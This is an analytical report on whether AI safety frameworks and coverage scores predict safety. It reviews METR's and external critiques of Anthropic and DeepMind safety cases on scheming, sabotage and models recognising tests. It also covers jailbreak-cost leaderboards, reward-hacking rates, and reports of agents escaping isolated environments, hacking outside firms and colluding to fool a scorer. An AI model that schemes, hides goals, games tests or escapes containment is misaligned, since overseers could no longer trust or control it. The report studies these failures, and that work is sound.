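An assessor could be careful about every input and still be wrong by 40 points through choosing the wrong row.

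### Why many assessors refuse to use numbers

The most thorough case against quantifying confidence comes from NASA. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods. They took each method's own worked example where they could, altered it, and looked for a result that no sensible engineer would accept. They found one for nine of the twelve. The other three can't be counted as passing, because two came without a reproducible example and the third's example was unsuitable for building a fair test.

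In one case, lowering the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.01% reduced the calculated confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. At 0.01%, the assessor is almost certain that the list has missed something.

Other methods let many strong subclaims hide a very weak one. If nineteen hazards each have 95% confidence and the twentieth has 5%, the plain average is still 90.5%. Coverage scores have the same weakness when points elsewhere can make up for a framework's zero on something essential.

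Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the methods work. Most proposers had offered a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. The main exceptions were an experiment with 31 master's students and an opinion survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

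Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method escapes these counterexamples because they check the logic first. A hazard list that is almost certainly incomplete would fail at that stage, so no one would calculate a score. They also multiply by their confidence in the side claim that the list is complete, so 90% confidence in the individual hazards and 85% in the list give 76.5% overall. This answers the counterexamples well, but it is not the controlled experiment or historical study that Graydon and Holloway wanted, and the yes-or-no verdict on the logic is a human judgment that could be wrong.

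Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, one of whom helped invent the method, chose not to report numbers for the DeepMind case. The likelihoods would have been highly subjective, the evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to real use. They graded the evidence in words instead, from "strong confirmation" through "mixed or neutral" to "disconfirmation". The two reviewers who did the grading found it a useful discipline but made little direct use of the grades.

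Expressing confidence in words also causes problems. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, on the other hand, managers trusted numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious unquantified worries about the shuttle's seals. Another problem, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), is that a qualitative defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged, whereas many real doubts should lower confidence a little.

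Numbers are probably most useful for finding which step of the argument matters most. An assessor can change one input, see how much the conclusion changes, and decide what to work on next, even if the overall number means little. Barrett, Fox and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 in roughly this way. They thought its comparative judgments would help with a deployment decision even if it could not give a trustworthy probability that the system was safe.

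### METR's review scheme

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports use a simpler scheme. METR summarises the company's case, then judges whether the information is adequate, whether the reasoning is analytically rigorous and whether METR agrees with the claim. It grades the issues it finds as minor, significant or critical. Leaving out necessary details is a problem with adequacy of information, while drawing too strong a conclusion from complete details is a problem with rigour.

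Keeping agreement with the conclusion separate is the most valuable feature, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. METR reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research and found significant issues with both information and rigour, but still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. With a single grade for depth, METR would have had to raise the report's grade because it agreed with the conclusion, or rate the risk higher because the argument was poor.

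METR also published its review of the report it first received, alongside an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Readers can therefore see what the company got wrong before anyone prompted it. They can't check everything, because METR drew on material that Anthropic has not made public. The grades also depend on judgment, so one reviewer might rate an issue significant and another might rate it critical.

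### The York critique

So far, the reviewer has examined an argument that someone else chose to make. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think many AI safety cases go wrong before the argument is chosen, because the developer never looked for hazards systematically.

In established industries, engineers define the system and its setting, identify the hazards, assess how likely and how severe the harm would be, and remove or reduce what they can. They keep a hazard log as they go, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case explains and justifies that record. Work on AI safety cases has tended to start from a few catastrophic dangers that already worried researchers. Feakins and colleagues say it is still unclear which hazards a frontier developer ought to identify. They ask, for instance, whether giving a model the wrong goal counts as a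 hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage.

They also want evidence from the whole life of a system, from the choice of training data to the model's retirement, because they object to developers building first and testing afterwards. In their example, a model picks up knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its training data, which is too large to clean completely. Training on human feedback makes harmful answers less common but does not stop them, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risks, including the chance that training on human feedback has made the model too eager to please its users.

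According to the critique, any argument that a system is safe overall needs completeness as a premise, and this applies to Feakins and colleagues as well. The top goal in their example GSN diagram is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it they examine two hazardous events, weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' goals). That is fine for an illustration, but a real safety case would also need a well-supported side claim that nothing else could cause a catastrophe.

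One reasonable defense of early AI safety case sketches is that they never claimed so much. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the first frameworks, said that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions" and that others could adapt the approach to decisions about training. A claim about a single hazard needs a complete list of the ways that hazard could come about, but not a complete list of hazards. When nobody knows how to write a full safety case for a frontier model, it makes sense to work out one part of the argument properly before attempting the whole. Feakins and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the field is new and that its evaluation methods are rigorous.

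Evidence from the design stage may also be harder to get for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to work out after the fact why an AI system is safe, because such systems lack the structure that could supply the reasons. This helps explain why AI developers rely so heavily on testing, but it gives no reason to trust the tests more. A developer that uses a sketch to justify a release is also not excused by the sketch's modest scope, because releasing a model exposes people to all of its hazards, including those the sketch left out.

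## What have close reviews of AI companies' safety arguments found?

Few outsiders have gone through an AI company's safety argument step by step and published what they found. METR published its first such review in October 2025, on Anthropic's pilot report about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025). In 2026 it reviewed two more Anthropic documents, and a separate team reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind. The sample is small and includes only companies that had published an argument detailed enough to review. Companies that publish less avoid such criticism, but their reasoning may be no better.

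### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February risk report, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe from automated research and development very low. The worry is that a model able to do most research work could speed up weapons development, or AI development itself, so much that power shifts suddenly or people lose control. Anthropic argued that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate research. It used AI research as the test case because it understands that field best.

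Anthropic's tests were no longer much help in ruling out that Opus 4.6 was as good as an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one in-house set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled this out only for a score below 0.6, a cutoff the test's designer had chosen by judgment. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met that threshold.

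METR obtained the survey questions. The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance of an automated researcher within three months at 1% had to choose the same option as one who put it at 45%. The survey results therefore can't distinguish between these estimates, and a 45% chance would not fit well with a very low risk.

Five of the 16 had initially answered differently. Three thought a drop-in replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five but not the 11 whose answers pointed to low risk. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it thought people might give more reassuring answers in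 a conversation than on a form.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic decided this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported a unanimous result anyway. METR wrote that it would have been more accurate to say fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the top of the survey that it was a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and it put the key question in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see" soon. METR rated this and the small sample as minor issues. It was more worried that respondents might be bad at this kind of assessment, because its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.

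Even a perfect survey would not have been enough, because it asked about full automation. METR thought a model could still speed up AI progress enormously and create the risks Anthropic had described if it did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research. Anthropic also gave no argument for its assumption that AI research would become automatable before other dangerous fields. METR thought the assumption was probably right, but wanted an argument for it.

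Readers of the public system card could see some of these problems. In a February 2026 reaction collected in *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the AI commentator thezvi, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the evidence "flimsy" and pointed out that only 11 of the 16 respondents had given a strong signal at first. The missing answer was harder to find. In a March review of another document that relied on the same survey, METR itself wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned otherwise only when Anthropic sent more details.

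### A weak argument for a true conclusion

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the original report.

METR agreed with Anthropic without endorsing its reasoning, and METR's criticisms are not a sign that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

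Anthropic was right, but how it argued still matters because part of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared only after the release. Months of uneventful public use can't help a company decide whether to release a model. Anthropic already had other information, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this meaningful when Anthropic shared it privately, but still needed the outside evidence.

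The method also has to work for later models. If a later model had a 40% chance of replacing a researcher within three months, staff who judged this correctly would all still choose the lowest answer, and Anthropic could report the same reassuring result. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people write in any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people, using more neutral wording, and using earlier warning signs, such as how quickly AI algorithms are becoming more efficient.

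### DeepMind's case against scheming

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines a more formal argument. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what it is and where it is running, and stealth on a par with the most skilled humans. The second is that Gemini lacks at least one of these, because it did badly on tests of each. If both branches hold, Gemini could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

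The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit. DeepMind had published its tests and volunteered many of the case's weaknesses. It had already noted 10 of the 20 defeaters the reviewers listed, but had not resolved them or estimated how much risk they carried.

The main claim in DeepMind's safety case was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but DeepMind did not define "severe harm" there. In another paper, it had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide what qualifies. The reviewers could not test the claim without a definition, so they supplied their own: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The claim was also too broad, because DeepMind argued only that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

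DeepMind did not describe the system its safety argument covered, so the reviewers drew up their own description. It had 11 components, including the people who assign and approve work, the model's memory, its tools and the safety monitors. DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself. A model may be able to do more with memory and tools than it can alone, so DeepMind needed to explain why results from testing the model should hold for the whole system.

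The most interesting weakness is in the premise about human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Its diagram of the argument labelled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees has historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled saboteurs.

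The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes of a software error. The CrowdStrike case refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, but the Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were also accidents, so DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm. It would then have to reword the premise and support the new version with more than a paragraph about what has historically been true.

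Some of DeepMind's citations were weaker than they looked, too. DeepMind cited Ngo, Chan and Mindermann for the premise about situational awareness, but they also discuss alignment failures that do not require such awareness.

DeepMind had 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine followed the same pattern, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two gave meaningful support to DeepMind's case and two were weak evidence against it. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini does not reliably do what these tests measure. The results gave only weak support to the broader claim that the safety case depends on, which is that Gemini lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

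It is unclear whether DeepMind ever used this case to decide on a release. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard they would expect for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant the case as research. They also argued that testing a model's behaviour from the outside can never provide enough assurance when the stakes are this high. If they are right, part of their verdict applies to any inability argument that depends on such tests, however good the tests are. Unlike METR, they gave no opinion on whether the model was dangerous.

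### What the review cost

The DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single round of comments on one claim about one model. The six reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. They therefore spent some of their time writing material that a developer would normally supply, such as the description of the system and an analysis of how harm could occur.

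A shorter review might have found many of the same problems. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues report that many of their final criticisms were already evident, at least in outline, when team members first read the case separately. With closer contact with its writers, they could have sent it back early and asked for the missing material.

Reviews need to be fast because safety cases go out of date. DeepMind published this one in May 2025 and meant it to cover only the model's immediate successors within four months, but the review came out in April 2026, long after that period had ended. METR took only three weeks to go from Anthropic's draft of a sabotage report to a finished review, helped by a shared chat channel and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

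### The sabotage report

That faster review is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It rated 15 of the report's claims and agreed or mostly agreed with 14, but found significant issues with the reasoning behind eight of the 15. It had no significant issues with how clearly Anthropic presented its evidence.

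METR was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. The assessment's finding of no dangerous goals depends on this claim. The doubt also applies to three of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered, because its case on those three relied on the assessment too.

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. METR expected models to recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or what difference it made. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more.

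Anthropic also used the staff survey as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not carry out ambitious sabotage, so the same weak evidence supported conclusions about two risks. METR thought more rigorous tests for ruling out dangerous abilities were still feasible.

Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic settled other points by answering METR privately. For example, it told METR that one experiment on covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

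Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future. METR has acknowledged that in its 2025 pilot it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried making its own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This makes METR less dependent on a company's choice of argument, although it still needs the company's cooperation.

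### Results without reasons

Most safety documents get far less attention than this. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch read what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about dangerous capabilities. He found that the companies mostly reported results without explaining why those results implied safety.

OpenAI gave its o3 model four biology tests. It scored close to the maximum on one and matched or beat human experts on the rest. OpenAI still concluded that o3 had not reached its threshold for high risk, and did not say what results would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests related to weapons of mass destruction, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its decision depended on.

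Low scores were not always reassuring either, because the companies sometimes did not try hard enough to bring out what their models could do. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better methods, the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still did not think the model was dangerous. Meta had reached a true conclusion by a bad argument, just as Anthropic would with its survey. Stein-Perlman admits to cherry-picking these examples of poor testing, so they don't show how common the problem was.

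Anthropic's more recent documents include more of the reasoning. The February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 follows its results on AI research with a separate section on what safety level they implied. The April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change Anthropic's assessment, which is close to what Stein-Perlman had asked for. Anthropic also now prints some thresholds next to the scores, so outsiders can see that Opus 4.6 passed the 0.6 mark and that Anthropic had to look for other evidence.

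These examples all come from one company, and a new heading does not guarantee a good argument under it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) complains that in August Anthropic conceded several objections without changing its conclusions. Small samples also remain a problem. Anthropic relied heavily on experts' opinions of Claude Mythos 5.1's work when it judged that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon, and only three experts gave feedback on the chemical side.

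### What a coverage count would have caught

A coverage count can detect that something is missing from a document. It is much worse at detecting that something in the document is no good. Most of the faults above are of the second kind:

| Fault | Would a coverage count have caught it? |
|---|---|
| DeepMind did not define "severe harm" | Yes |
| DeepMind did not describe the deployed system | Yes, if the list asks for a description |
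| Companies reported results without reasons | Partly: a scorer can see that an explanation is missing, but not that it is wrong |
| Anthropic did not analyse in depth how often its model recognised tests | Probably not, because Anthropic did discuss the subject |
| The lowest survey answer was "under 50%" | No |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative | No |
| DeepMind's premise about oversight had little support | No, and the label "threat modelling and examples" might have earned credit |
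| Eleven tests amounted to about three | No, and a count of tests would have rewarded all eleven |

Where counting works, it takes far less effort than close review. SaferAI's scorers had already marked down Google DeepMind's safety framework for using "severe harm" without a definition, the same gap that a team of six found in the safety case during a three-month review.

Now that reviewers have found the other faults, a rubric could include them. Graders could check, for example, whether a staff survey offers an answer below 1%, or whether a company's tests are independent of one another. That would catch the same mistakes if they recur, but finding them the first time took close reading, and the next company's survey may have a flaw that isn't on any list.

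Counting can also miss a conflict between two parts of a document. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (April 2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five companies' frameworks. They pointed out that Anthropic's policy at the time promised to make a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk. The same policy left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because Anthropic did not yet understand it well enough. A scorer could reasonably credit both the promise and the candour about persuasion. A reader who compares the two passages will see that Anthropic could not keep the promise without first showing that the risk from persuasion was small.

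Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate their total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of, even if the estimate is a guess. They believe building superintelligence with today's knowledge would most likely end in disaster, so few frameworks could satisfy them. Their point about persuasion holds even if they are wrong about superintelligence.

Reviewers cannot find some faults from the document alone. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic listed classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous exchanges, among its protections against biological weapons. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it disclosed that the classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models this way and generated about 133 million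 exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A reviewer judging the February report by coverage would have given Anthropic credit for the classifiers. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. To find the gap, a reviewer of those sections would have had to ask which traffic the classifiers covered and check the answer against Anthropic's own records.

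## Do companies with higher coverage scores have safer AI systems?

Stelling and colleagues assume that better frameworks go with lower risk, and no published study appears to have tested that assumption.

A correlation between scores and safety would also not be enough to support Stelling and colleagues' argument that better frameworks would make AI safer. Companies that take safety seriously might tend to write fuller frameworks and also build safer models. Scores and safety would then be correlated, but a careless company could copy its rivals' best paragraphs and raise its score without making anything safer. That might not matter to a customer choosing between two models, who only needs the score to predict which is safer. It matters for Stelling and colleagues' argument because they are describing what would happen if companies improved their frameworks.

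Outsiders can at least start to check the prediction, since several groups now test AI models themselves and publish the results.

### What it costs to break a safeguard

In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from each of four leading models with a chemical, biological or cyber attack (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The testers ran several hundred thousand prompts under identical conditions, looking for a "universal jailbreak", which they define as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A model's safeguards are stronger if a universal jailbreak costs more to find.

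They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. Breaking xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 for every domain, or $24 for cyberattacks alone.

SaferAI scored Anthropic at 34%, OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 16%, so the two models that held up in FAR.AI's tests came from the two companies with the higher scores. SaferAI scored the companies' 2025 frameworks well before FAR.AI tested these models, so nobody could have adjusted the scores to fit the results.

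But four companies are very few. If framework scores had nothing to do with safeguards, any two of the four might have come out on top, and the number of possible pairs is

$$\binom{4}{2} = 6.$$

Chance would therefore produce this match one time in six. The order of the bottom two also matches, because Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini. Including that order gives twelve possible results, so chance would produce the full match one time in twelve. That is still above researchers' conventional threshold of one in twenty.

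If the match is not luck, resources could explain it. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. A company with many safety staff can do this work and also write a detailed framework. Overall wealth can't be the explanation, because Google is far richer than Anthropic. Spending on safety might be, but outsiders can't easily find out how much a company spends. The Future of Life Institute says that companies rarely disclose even what they invest in cybersecurity to protect their models.

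The frameworks may also partly explain the results. A rule that a model must have certain safeguards before release gives safety staff a reason to delay it. FAR.AI mentions that one leading developer recently delayed a launch until it could add stronger biological and cyber safeguards. Four results are not enough to choose between these explanations.

### Framework grades and harm grades

The AI Safety Index matches FAR.AI's results less clearly, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C in the summer 2026 edition and OpenAI is ahead only in the scores behind those grades. The index also isn't independent support for SaferAI's scores, since it uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

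The index's experts grade the frameworks of nine companies and, separately, the current harms from their AI. The second grade is based partly on safety benchmarks and how well safeguards resist attack, but also on privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use. The rank correlation between the two grades is about 0.74, where 1 would mean that both grades rank the companies in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship.

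Nearly all of the overall correlation comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which took the top three places on both lists. Among the other six companies, the correlation is about 0.06. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework and got a C- for current harms. Meta, whose framework SaferAI ranked fourth of twelve, got a D-, and xAI got an F.

Samples of four and six companies are too small to establish whether there is a relationship. The grades are also imperfect evidence about harm. The same panel produced both sets of grades, and an expert who admired a company's framework may have graded its harms more generously. One of the experts called the current harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

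### Other tests, other winners

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, including two on misuse. For chemical and biological weapons, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. That chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

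Those rates sound low, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, twenty of them would get past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards at least once with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.029)^{20} \approx 0.45,$$

and past Gemini 4 Neon's with a probability of about 0.72. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

Gray Swan also measures "reward hacking", which means cheating to complete a task. In one case, an agent with instructions to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. The four developers compare as follows:

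| Developer | SaferAI framework score | Cost to break, from FAR.AI | Share of runs with cheating, from Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Over $14,000 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | 33% | Over $14,000 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Under $300 | 8.0% to 19.5% (Gemini 4 models), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
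| xAI | 16% | $58 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead again on this test, which is unrelated to misuse. This is probably the best evidence that the framework scores measure something real. But the test covers the same four companies, so any advantage the top two have in staff or money would affect these results too.

The differences within a company are nearly as striking. Google's models cheated at rates from 8.0% to 62.8%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at 18.6%, cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Gray Swan dates its reports on the two only six days apart. Google has one framework for all its models, so the framework's score can't explain why one cheats much more than another. Whether Google looks better or worse than xAI also depends on which Google model the reader picks.

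The order changes on some tests. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 came first on a biology test from the company LatchBio and was the only system to score above 50% both at refusing hazardous tasks and at completing routine ones. FAR.AI tested an earlier Grok, so xAI may have improved its safeguards since then. The two tests also measure different things. A developer could make its model very hard to break by blocking a lot of legitimate biology, which would lower its score on LatchBio's test but not on FAR.AI's. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which covers earlier models, attributes two-thirds of one set of refusals to filters that blocked the request before the model could respond.

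Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index meant to strike this balance. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving refusals more weight. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or child abuse. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy for now, and it does not test whether an agent misbehaves while doing ordinary work. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models without any outside filters, as an attacker could. A difference in scores between a closed model and an open one may therefore come from the filters rather than the models.

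A test can also fail to distinguish between the companies. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an exercise in which investigators from the US Government Accountability Office asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violence and with damaging infrastructure. All four refused at first, but within 12 hours on each platform, the investigators had information that the office judged viable for planning an attack. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's findings, because a test that only records whether safeguards eventually failed doesn't show how much effort that took. But someone comparing framework scores with this result alone would find no relationship.

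### Risks from inside the company

Resistance to misuse is only part of safety. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into outside companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test in July. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

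On FAR.AI's leaderboard, published the same month, OpenAI's safeguards against outside attackers were among the best of the four companies', but they didn't protect against its own agents attacking someone else. The two companies with the highest framework scores are also the two in these reports. That doesn't mean they are more dangerous than Google or xAI, which may have had no such incidents or may not have detected or disclosed them. Companies with more capable agents also have more opportunities for this kind of failure.

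OpenAI's models then had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's December results. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem in its newer models, or Gray Swan's 25 scenarios may not resemble the conditions in which the July agents went wrong. The margins of error are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

### Do companies do what they promise?

A framework can reduce risk only if the company follows it, and xAI broke its own when it released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues add in a footnote that Grok 4 exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework at release. xAI published its final framework the following month without the draft's specific capability thresholds, so someone reading only the final version could not tell that a model had crossed any of them.

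Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were among the six developers that had not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. The AI Safety Index later gave Mistral an F for current harms and Z.ai a C-. Breaking this promise is therefore weak evidence by itself of how a company's models behave.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. Some of the pledges now depend on what competitors do. The institute also found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring statements did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

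Even Anthropic, the top scorer, has had lapses, such as failing to run its classifiers on its human feedback platforms. This looks like an oversight rather than a decision to break a promise, but it still left the people using those platforms with less protection.

Individual cases like these don't show how often companies keep their promises, and simply counting broken promises would mislead. Companies with high coverage scores have generally made more and firmer promises, so they have more chances to break one. A company that says only that it "may consider" an outside audit can't break its word by skipping it. A fairer measure would be the share of specific, dated promises that each company kept.

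California's frontier AI law may eventually supply some of the evidence. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

### A study that would answer the question

In a proper test, before anyone knew the results, researchers would score a set of safety documents by coverage, publish the scores and weights, and state which outcomes they would compare the scores with and how. Otherwise, someone could choose FAR.AI's leaderboard to argue that the scores work, or LatchBio's test to argue that they don't.

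Catastrophes are too rare to serve as the outcome, so the researchers would need several more common ones:

- the cost of breaking a model's safeguards
- how often the model cheats on ordinary tasks
- serious incidents that outsiders discover, since a company's own disclosures depend on how hard it looks
- the share of checkable promises that the company keeps

None of these is easy to measure. GovAI's report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test also change from one day to the next, apparently because developers keep adjusting their safeguards. Researchers would have to test each model repeatedly, on dates the developer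 did not know in advance.

The shortage of companies is a bigger obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly strong correlation of 0.5, at the usual one-in-twenty threshold, a study needs about 29 independent observations. Stelling and colleagues had twelve frameworks. Testing more models from each company helps less than it might seem, because models from the same company resemble one another. If $k$ companies each contribute $m$ models, and $\rho$ is the correlation between models from the same company, the study is worth roughly

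$$\frac{km}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent observations. Twelve companies with six models each provide 72 models, but if $\rho$ is 0.5 they are worth only about 21 observations. Adding more models could never raise this above 24.

Companies' revisions of their frameworks would be better evidence. Researchers could rescore a company whenever it published a new version, then check whether the safety of its later models improved more than at companies that had changed nothing. Comparing a company with its own past removes differences that stay fixed, such as Google's wealth, but a company might also hire more safety staff around the time it revises its framework. The researchers would therefore need figures for safety staff and spending, probably shared in confidence, and a measure of each model's capability.

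To compare coverage with depth, at least two other reviewers would rate the arguments in each of the same documents, working separately and without knowing the coverage scores or the test results. System cards and risk reports would suit this better than frameworks, because they make claims about particular models. Full reviews would take too long. The DeepMind review took four person-months, and at that rate reviewing all 72 documents once would take 24 person-years. A few days per document might be enough, because the DeepMind reviewers noticed many of their eventual criticisms on first reading.

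The researchers would then predict the outcomes from company resources and model capability alone, and test whether adding the coverage scores or the depth ratings improved the predictions. They should include many documents on which the two methods disagree, such as a complete system card with poor arguments or a narrow one with good evidence. When both methods rate a document highly, they make the same prediction, so the outcome can't show which is more accurate.

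## Did checklists and audits predict accidents and deaths in other industries?

Nobody can yet compare AI companies' scores with a record of catastrophes. But older industries have had many accidents, and investigators have often reviewed the safety documents afterwards. In medicine and food hygiene, researchers have also compared inspection results with deaths and illness across many institutions.

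### The Nimrod safety case

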